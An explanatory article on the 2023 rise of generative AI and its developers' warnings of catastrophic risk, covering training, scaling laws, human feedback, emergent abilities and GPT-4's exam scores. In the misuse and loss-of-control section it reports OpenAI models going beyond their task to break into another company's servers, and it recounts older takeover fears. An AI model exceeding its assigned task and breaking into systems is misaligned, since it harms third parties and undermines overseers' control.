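# The 2023 jump in generative AI and its developers' warnings of catastrophic risk

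## Background: the models, the companies and the kinds of risk

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces new text, images, code or sound, unlike AI that only classifies or ranks, such as a spam filter. It reached a mass public after the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free online chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Six months later, the heads of OpenAI and two competitors, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People have argued ever since about whether the technology justified such a warning and why the companies selling it gave one.

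### How a language model works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then be used for many tasks. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit passes numbers to the next layer, and every connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that the algorithm adjusts them whenever the network makes a mistake on its training data.

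Given the words "She filled the kettle and made a cup of", the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It might give 0.70 to "tea", 0.20 to "coffee" and almost nothing to "gravel". The sentence comes from an existing document, so the training program can look up the word that actually followed. If it was "tea", the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that word, here −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If the network had given "tea" only 0.05, the penalty would have been about 3.0. The algorithm then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the program goes on to the next piece of text. To write text, the network makes the same kind of prediction, the software adds one of the likelier continuations to the text, and the network predicts again.

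A model learns facts, grammar, law or programming only insofar as they help with prediction, because nothing in this procedure refers to them. Some observers thought this severely limited what such models could do. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) quotes Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who wrote in 2020 that OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 was an extraordinary piece of technology but about as intelligent as "an old typewriter".

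Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the amount of its training data and its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They count these in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The social media company Meta released Llama in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion pieces of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each piece of text, so the training took roughly 6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

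Calculations on that scale need specialised chips, and a leading developer today runs tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first long stage of training, called pre-training, produces a base model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and build it into a product with a chat window and filters. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Few organisations make one because of the expense.

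### The companies and the race

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit with the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. It promised to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole and to spread it as widely and evenly as possible. The promise alarmed some people who already worried about AI. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex blog post about the announcement, opens with a parable in which the world's elites send every household instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb. By 2023 Musk had left, Altman was chief executive, and the non-profit's board controlled a commercial company in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. OpenAI no longer gave away the parameters of its best models.

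Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis and two colleagues had founded in 2010 and that Google had bought in 2014. Hassabis led the combined laboratory. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design on which ChatGPT depends, in 2017. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a much smaller company, in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. It released a chatbot called Claude in March 2023. Unlike the other companies, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let almost anyone download and use the parameters of its model Llama 2 from July 2023. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed the talk of extinction.

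OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a "research preview" to collect users' feedback, and nobody at the company seems to have planned it as the start of a race. According to a press account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted, many employees did not notice the launch, and some who did bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. A million people tried it in five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

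Competitors responded within weeks. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot, Bard, and the next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with an OpenAI model inside. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, which did well on professional exams, and Anthropic released Claude on the same day. Three of the companies setting this pace had leaders who also gave the warnings of catastrophic risk. The speed of the releases soon became part of the case for worry. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) listed competition as a source of danger in its own right, because it can push companies to release systems they know to be unsafe, even when all of them would prefer that none did.

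### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass death, from which humanity could recover. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) distinguished the two by how badly an event affects people and how many it affects, including future generations. He called an event existential only if it would kill people, or permanently and drastically worsen their lives, across all or almost all generations to come.

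An engineered virus that killed 100 million people, a little more than 1% of people now alive, would be among the worst events in history. It would still not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. Humanity recovered from the Black Death, which killed 200 million people by the estimate Hendrycks and colleagues use, when the world's population was far smaller. Bostrom points out that the two world wars and the Spanish flu are barely visible on a graph of world population over the last century.

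A permanent dictatorship is harder to classify. A regime that used AI to take control of the whole world, and that nobody could ever remove, might kill rather few people. It would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if it ruined life for every later generation. But Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that someone living shortly after such a takeover could not know whether it would last. If the regime collapsed after eighty years, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe by that definition. Greaves therefore leans towards a definition based on expected loss, under which the takeover counts as soon as it makes the loss of most of the future's value sufficiently likely.

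The death of everyone is extinction by definition, but people disagree about how much worse it is than a disaster with survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population and a war that kills 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. Most people think the opposite. Bostrom calculated that 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century. By this calculation, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would be worth 100 million lives (10⁸).

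Some people find this arithmetic very persuasive, while others are unmoved. It assumes that a life that never begins is the same kind of loss as a life cut short, and Greaves notes that several positions in population ethics do not clearly support that assumption. The warnings of 2023 do not depend on it, because the deaths of eight billion living people would be reason enough to take a modest probability of extinction seriously.

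People outside philosophy use "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" loosely, which causes confusion. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (Domestic Security), in a part that became law three weeks after ChatGPT's release, defines "existential risk" as the potential for human extinction only. A permanent dictatorship falls outside that definition, though it would presumably come under the same law's "global catastrophic risk", which covers events that seriously set back civilisation worldwide. Hendrycks and colleagues use "catastrophic" as the broad term and treat existential threats as its extreme end. So a speaker who warns of catastrophe may mean 100 million deaths or human extinction, and listeners can tell which only from the context.

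### Misuse and loss of control

An AI disaster could result from misuse or loss of control. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduce misuse with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world but lacked the means. In 1995 its members released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The fear is that AI will give such groups the skill they lack. Hendrycks and colleagues also recount how, in 2022, researchers took a system for designing harmless medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known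 agent. The system was doing what its operators asked, not malfunctioning. Its output was only designs on a computer, and making the substances would have been a further problem.

Recent incidents show both misuse and loss of control on a small scale. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes a case of misuse, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which hackers used Anthropic's AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had gone beyond their assigned task and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand, and the episode was far from unstoppable. It is still a minor example of the loss of control that people fear on a larger scale.

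The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters because the remedies differ. Restricting access to dangerous models helps against terrorists but does little about a model that its own developer cannot control. A perfectly obedient model would solve the problem of control, but it would also obey a malicious owner. The two risks can also combine. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss people who might deliberately release an uncontrolled AI agent, which would begin as misuse and could end with nobody in control.

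### An older fear

People worried about machines taking over before any machine could do it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture to a discussion society in Manchester, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) argued that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He made this prediction in a single sentence at the end, citing Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and did not say what anyone should do about it.

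The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine may finish acting before its operators understand what it is doing, when it is too late for switching it off to help. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine pursues exactly the objective it was given, but the owner had described that objective badly. ABC News summarises Wiener as warning that machines would pursue objectives of their own, which is nearly the opposite of the problem in this example.

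Altman wrote about the dangers of AI in two 2015 blog posts, *Machine Intelligence* and *Machine intelligence, part 2*, when he was president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". (It is now usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.) He thought a machine was unlikely to kill people out of hatred, but it might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. In the second post, he asked governments to regulate and distinguished malicious users from what he called the "accident" case. He thanked the readers of his drafts, especially Dario Amodei, the future head of Anthropic. In June 2015, Altman told a conference that AI would probably lead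 to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies", as Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*.

The 2023 warnings therefore repeated older ones, but the people giving them were in a new position. In 2015 Altman had no AI product to sell and thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away. By the spring of 2023 he ran the company behind the best-known AI product in the world, and he, Hassabis and Amodei were saying that successors to their own products might lead to disaster. Similar fears appeared early in press coverage. Pedersen examined 55 articles on ChatGPT and education published in *The Globe and Mail* and *The Economist* by 20 May 2023, and found the theme of vulnerability, fear and existential risk in 19 of them. The category is broad, so the count is weak evidence of concern about extinction in particular.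 Pedersen also saw a crisis of credibility in the coverage, as scientists and chief executives voiced alarm about their own inventions.

### Dates, November 2022 to December 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. |
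| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes public that he has left Google and can now speak freely about AI's dangers. |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies before a subcommittee of the US Senate. |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction. |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House. |
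| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. |
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days. |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators for the European Union's member states and parliament reach political agreement on the AI Act. |

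## What changed in the models: scale, human feedback and general use

Most of ChatGPT's knowledge and skill came from the scale of its training. Ordinary people could use that skill because OpenAI had also trained the model to follow instructions and given it a chat interface. Researchers already had a formula to predict from the scale of training how well a model would guess the next piece of text, but this turned out to be a poor guide to what the model would be able to do.

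### Scale

A model's loss is its average prediction penalty per token, or piece of text. In 2020 a group that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, both later co-founders of Anthropic, showed that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. They advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Over the next two years the big laboratories mostly added parameters.

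Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

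The table works it out for OpenAI's GPT-3 and for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size. In its predicted loss, the third term, for data, is four times as large as the second, for parameters. Doubling the training text would have lowered the predicted loss by 0.044, while using the same extra compute to double the parameters would have lowered it by only 0.013. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion. To check this, they built Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the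 parameters and more than four times the text, and it did better on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from history to law, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. A year later, Meta's largest Llama model used nearly the same combination of size and training data.

A small fall in loss, from 1.99 to 1.94, came with a seven-point gain on MMLU. The fall means that the probability the model typically gives to the right token rose from 13.6% to 14.4%. Even the ideal predictor would reach only about 18%.

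The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots on a published graph, then refitted the formula. The original constants imply using about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. Part of the error came from rounding β, and the rest from a fitting program that stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The new fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It gives a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which is about half the original gap between them, and agrees with the ratio of 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice still holds under further changes to the method. Developers could therefore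 rely more on the rule about balancing size and data than on any particular number from the formula.

### Training on human feedback

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, continues the text it is given. If a user types "Write a short story about a bear who goes to the beach", a likely continuation is another writing exercise, because sentences like that often appear in lists of exercises. A larger model writes more fluently but makes the same kind of mistake. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in its InstructGPT models.

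OpenAI hired 40 contractors through a screening test. They first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had made up themselves, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model then produced several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors ranked the answers from best to worst. Ranking was an efficient way to collect judgments because one ranking of four answers contains six comparisons between pairs. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer a number estimating how much the contractors would like it.

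The last stage used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and no longer needed the contractors. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. All the stages together used fewer than 80,000 prompts, a tiny amount of data compared with the 300 billion tokens used to pre-train GPT-3.

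The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should draw only on the text supplied, InstructGPT models invented information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a question with a false premise. Their scores on some standard tests also fell, until OpenAI mixed some ordinary pre-training back in.

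The contractors were judging whether an answer did what the customer had asked, so the small model could win the comparison even if it knew less than the large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has better evidence on knowledge. GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human feedback. At that time, human feedback mainly made existing abilities usable.

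### One model for many tasks

Before GPT-3, developers usually trained or adjusted a separate model for each job, such as translating, classifying complaints or answering questions. GPT-3 popularised prompting, in which the user describes the task in ordinary text and the model's weights don't change. If a prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence, the model will translate the fourth.

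OpenAI's customers used its models for many kinds of tasks. In the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by purpose, 45.6% asked the model to write something, 12.4% asked an open question, 11.2% asked for ideas and 6.6% asked it to rewrite a text. Chat made up only 8.4%, and classification, a staple of academic research on language software, made up 3.5%. This helps explain why OpenAI's contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that the company had trained on public collections of academic tasks, even though those tasks also came with instructions. InstructGPT could also answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in its instruction training.

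OpenAI described ChatGPT at its launch as a sibling of InstructGPT, and had trained it in much the same way, with conversations added. The chat window sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so a user who dislikes an answer can type "shorter, and leave out the jargon" without explaining the task again. Someone who had never heard of prompting could find out by trial and error what the model was good for. OpenAI had published the training method eight months earlier, but according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea of emergence across the sciences, the release surprised AI researchers as well as the public, and some researchers had thought such abilities were a decade away.

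Safety testing is harder for a general model than for a chess program, whose maker knows what to test. Nobody has listed everything a general model can do, and its users will find some of its abilities before its maker does.

### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

Training GPT-4 was too expensive to repeat, so OpenAI wanted to predict the result. It trained much smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to these losses, where C is training compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Shortly after the main run began, OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted the final loss. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula because OpenAI kept GPT-4's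 size, compute and training data secret, citing competition and safety.

OpenAI also predicted part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. The forecasts were very accurate for the group whose results OpenAI showed and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

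The method, however, works only on problems that even the small models solve at least once in many attempts, because a curve cannot be extrapolated from a success rate of zero. It can forecast how much better a larger model will become at something smaller models occasionally do, but not whether it will gain abilities they lack entirely, which a forecaster worried about danger would want to know.

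OpenAI admitted that some abilities "remain hard to predict" and gave the example of a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether accepting a bet was a good decision. Suppose a man accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and he happens to win. Accepting was still a bad decision, but earlier models had become worse at such questions as they grew, apparently because the lucky outcome misled them. GPT-4 reversed that trend and got nearly all of the questions right.

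OpenAI has since published more of its loss figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, put the loss on held-out code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The probability typically given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards this measure as the key to following progress in AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a sour reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. That seems a fair criticism of the forecasts made in 2023. OpenAI could roughly predict the loss, but it had no comparable way to predict that a fall of 0.08 would take its models from the bottom tenth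 to the top tenth on a simulated bar exam.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), published five months before ChatGPT's release, collected dozens of cases in which small models failed at a task and large ones succeeded. It defined an ability as emergent if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. On MMLU, models with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

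Experts can easily misread why a model fails. In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was to blame, and suggested trying a different kind of model. But more scale was enough. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it passed the test.

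Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, its chance of getting all ten right is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy at each step | Chance that all ten steps are right | Average number of wrong steps |
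|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4.0 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When researchers give credit only for perfect answers, models' scores stay near zero and then jump, even though the same models improve steadily when researchers count wrong steps. Small tests make the illusion worse. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will more often than not score exactly zero on a test of 100 questions that each take many steps, and will look as if it cannot do the task at all.

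Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also examined the abilities labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules. One rule requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks or none. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

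Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this, warning that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving while the scores were still flat. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long chain of correct steps.

Later experiments support that doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, using two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the right option. Performance still stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, then rose sharply. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested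 them on additions of a length not seen in training. Even under a continuous measure, the results fell into clusters, whereas a purely gradual process would have spread them around a single average. Chance therefore seems to play some part in whether a given model acquires a skill.

The scoring effect explains the arithmetic cases that made emergence famous well, but it does not explain everything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reaches the same conclusion and leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the network.

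### What this means for forecasting danger

Some people found the mirage result reassuring. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that in bigger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". If the underlying progress is smooth, a developer can in principle predict a dangerous ability before it appears.

Using a gradual measure to predict dangerous abilities has two difficulties. Someone must choose the right measure beforehand and test smaller models on it, which is hard to do for a danger nobody has thought of. Harm also often depends on completing the whole task. A hacker who must get through ten stages to reach a company's data gets nothing from completing nine, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for judging the risk to the victim, even if it is misleading about the model. If the chance of success at each stage rises from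 80% to 95%, the hacker's chance of reaching the data rises from 11% to 60%.

The chance of completing all ten steps can also jump with no change in the model. If the hacker's software detects a failed step and retries it once, with an independent chance of success, the success rate per step rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 66%. A laboratory that tested the model without the retry would have badly underestimated the hacker's chance of success.

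Researchers have since tried to measure how often forecasts of ability work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple curve as the loss fell for 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better. The models they examined were small, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques may fix some of this, but forecasts that fail this often are a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous skill.

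Multiple-choice tests are popular because they are easy to mark, but they are part of the reason that the abilities of larger models are hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of these tests to the wrong options. A model can give the right option a higher probability than its predecessor did and still get the question wrong, if it now gives a wrong option an even higher one. Forecasters therefore have to predict how the model will treat every wrong option as well as the right one.

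Forecasters can say with some confidence that a model with a lower error in predicting text will be more capable overall, but with much less confidence whether it will be able to do a particular task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 models on 12 benchmarks in which the correlation between test scores and prediction error was about −0.95. Most fears about AI concern particular tasks, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a network.

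Loss has also become a less complete guide to capability since 2023, because developers now do far more training after pre-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produces "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before replying. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but points out that it does not reflect this later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that reasoning models with downloadable weights still improve at a fixed loss, about half as fast as the best such models do overall. He was unsure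 whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

Models with similar training compute can differ widely in capability for the same reason, which is a problem for laws that use compute as a threshold. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore sets out to forecast the best performance that developers can reach with a given amount of compute, rather than the average. This forecast is more useful for assessing danger, since one unusually capable model may be enough to cause harm.

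Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Someone in 2023 who had seen those figures in advance might have concluded that progress was about to stop.

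## Whether 2023 was a jump or a point on a trend

People who call 2023 a jump in AI can mean that a new model scored higher than its predecessor, that progress became faster, that one model could do a wider range of tasks, or that the public noticed. One of these is often true without the others. For example, a model can score much higher than its predecessor because more time passed between them, even if the rate of progress hasn't changed. GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5, and ChatGPT made the public notice. The range of tasks one model could do had been widening since GPT-3 in 2020. There is only weak evidence that progress became faster in 2023, and much better evidence that it did from 2024.

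### GPT-4's scores

OpenAI tested both models on exams written for people, without training GPT-4 specifically for those exams, and on standard language model tests. Several results in the table hardly changed from one model to the other.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for licensing US lawyers | 213 / 400 | 298 / 400 |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | 149 / 180 | 163 / 180 |
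| AP Calculus BC (graded 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, Python programming | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM-8K, grade-school mathematics | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| AP English Literature (graded 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing, for graduate school | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics competition | 36 / 150 | 30 / 150 |

American school pupils take Advanced Placement (AP) exams for university credit. GPT-4 got a higher grade than GPT-3.5 on nine of the 15 that OpenAI tried and the same grade on the other six. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade on three of those six, but both models got a 2 on the two English exams. Both models also ranked in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. On the AMC 10, both scored below the 37.5 points that a blank paper would earn, since each of the 25 questions is worth 1.5 points if left unanswered.

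Some of the larger gains depend on what GPT-4 is compared with. On HumanEval, it was 19 points ahead of GPT-3.5, but only about one point ahead of an earlier system that combined GPT-3.5 with a method called CodeT. OpenAI had also put some of GSM-8K's practice questions into GPT-4's training data, so its 92% score on that test overstates its ability. On 5,214 requests from users, raters who did not know which model wrote which answer preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. The corresponding figure for InstructGPT against the original GPT-3 was 85%. The raters and requests were different, but by this rough measure the step from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, which the public never saw, was larger than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

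GPT-4 widened the range of tasks a model could do. It accepted images as well as text, and when OpenAI translated the MMLU benchmark into 26 other languages, GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of them than any earlier model had in English. But GPT-3 could already do many kinds of tasks, and GPT-4 extended that range and made the results more reliable.

Release dates also made progress look faster than it was. GPT-3.5 was a year old when GPT-4 came out, but most users had first tried it in ChatGPT less than four months earlier.

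### The bar exam claim

The most famous of these results was that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of candidates, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. Martínez (2023), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, looked for the source of that ranking. The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI did not document how it had arrived at one. The top-10% figure matches a chart for people who took the Illinois bar exam in February, most of whom were retaking it after failing in July. Among the July candidates, GPT-4's score of 298 would be at about the 68th percentile.

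Martínez then estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time candidates nationally. Their average score is about 287.6. He assumed that the scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. By this estimate, GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall, the 79th on the multiple-choice half and the 42nd on the essays.

People who passed the exam better represent practising lawyers. Among them, GPT-4 falls to about the 45th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. The paper's abstract gives the overall figure as 48th, but 45th fits the method. On Martínez's curve, about 30% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. So of every 100 candidates, about 70 pass, and GPT-4 outscores 32 of those, or a little over 45%. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the essay score because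 the grading had departed from the official procedure.

This weakens the comparison with lawyers much more than the comparison with GPT-3.5, which was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates by the same method. A rise from the 2nd to the 62nd percentile in one generation of models is still very large. It looks especially dramatic in percentiles because most people's scores are close to the middle, so a gain of 85 points moves a candidate ahead of more than half of all candidates.

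GPT-4's training data may also have included the exam questions. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, argues that readers must assume it contained all earlier bar exam questions and their answers. OpenAI described a check for this on every exam, although *Caveat Lector* says the documentation mentions none for the bar exam. OpenAI found a minority of the questions in the training data, scored each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. The check may have missed close paraphrases, and outsiders cannot look for them because the training data is secret. Still, GPT-3.5 was presumably trained on much of the same material, so prior exposure is a poor explanation for the gap between the two models.

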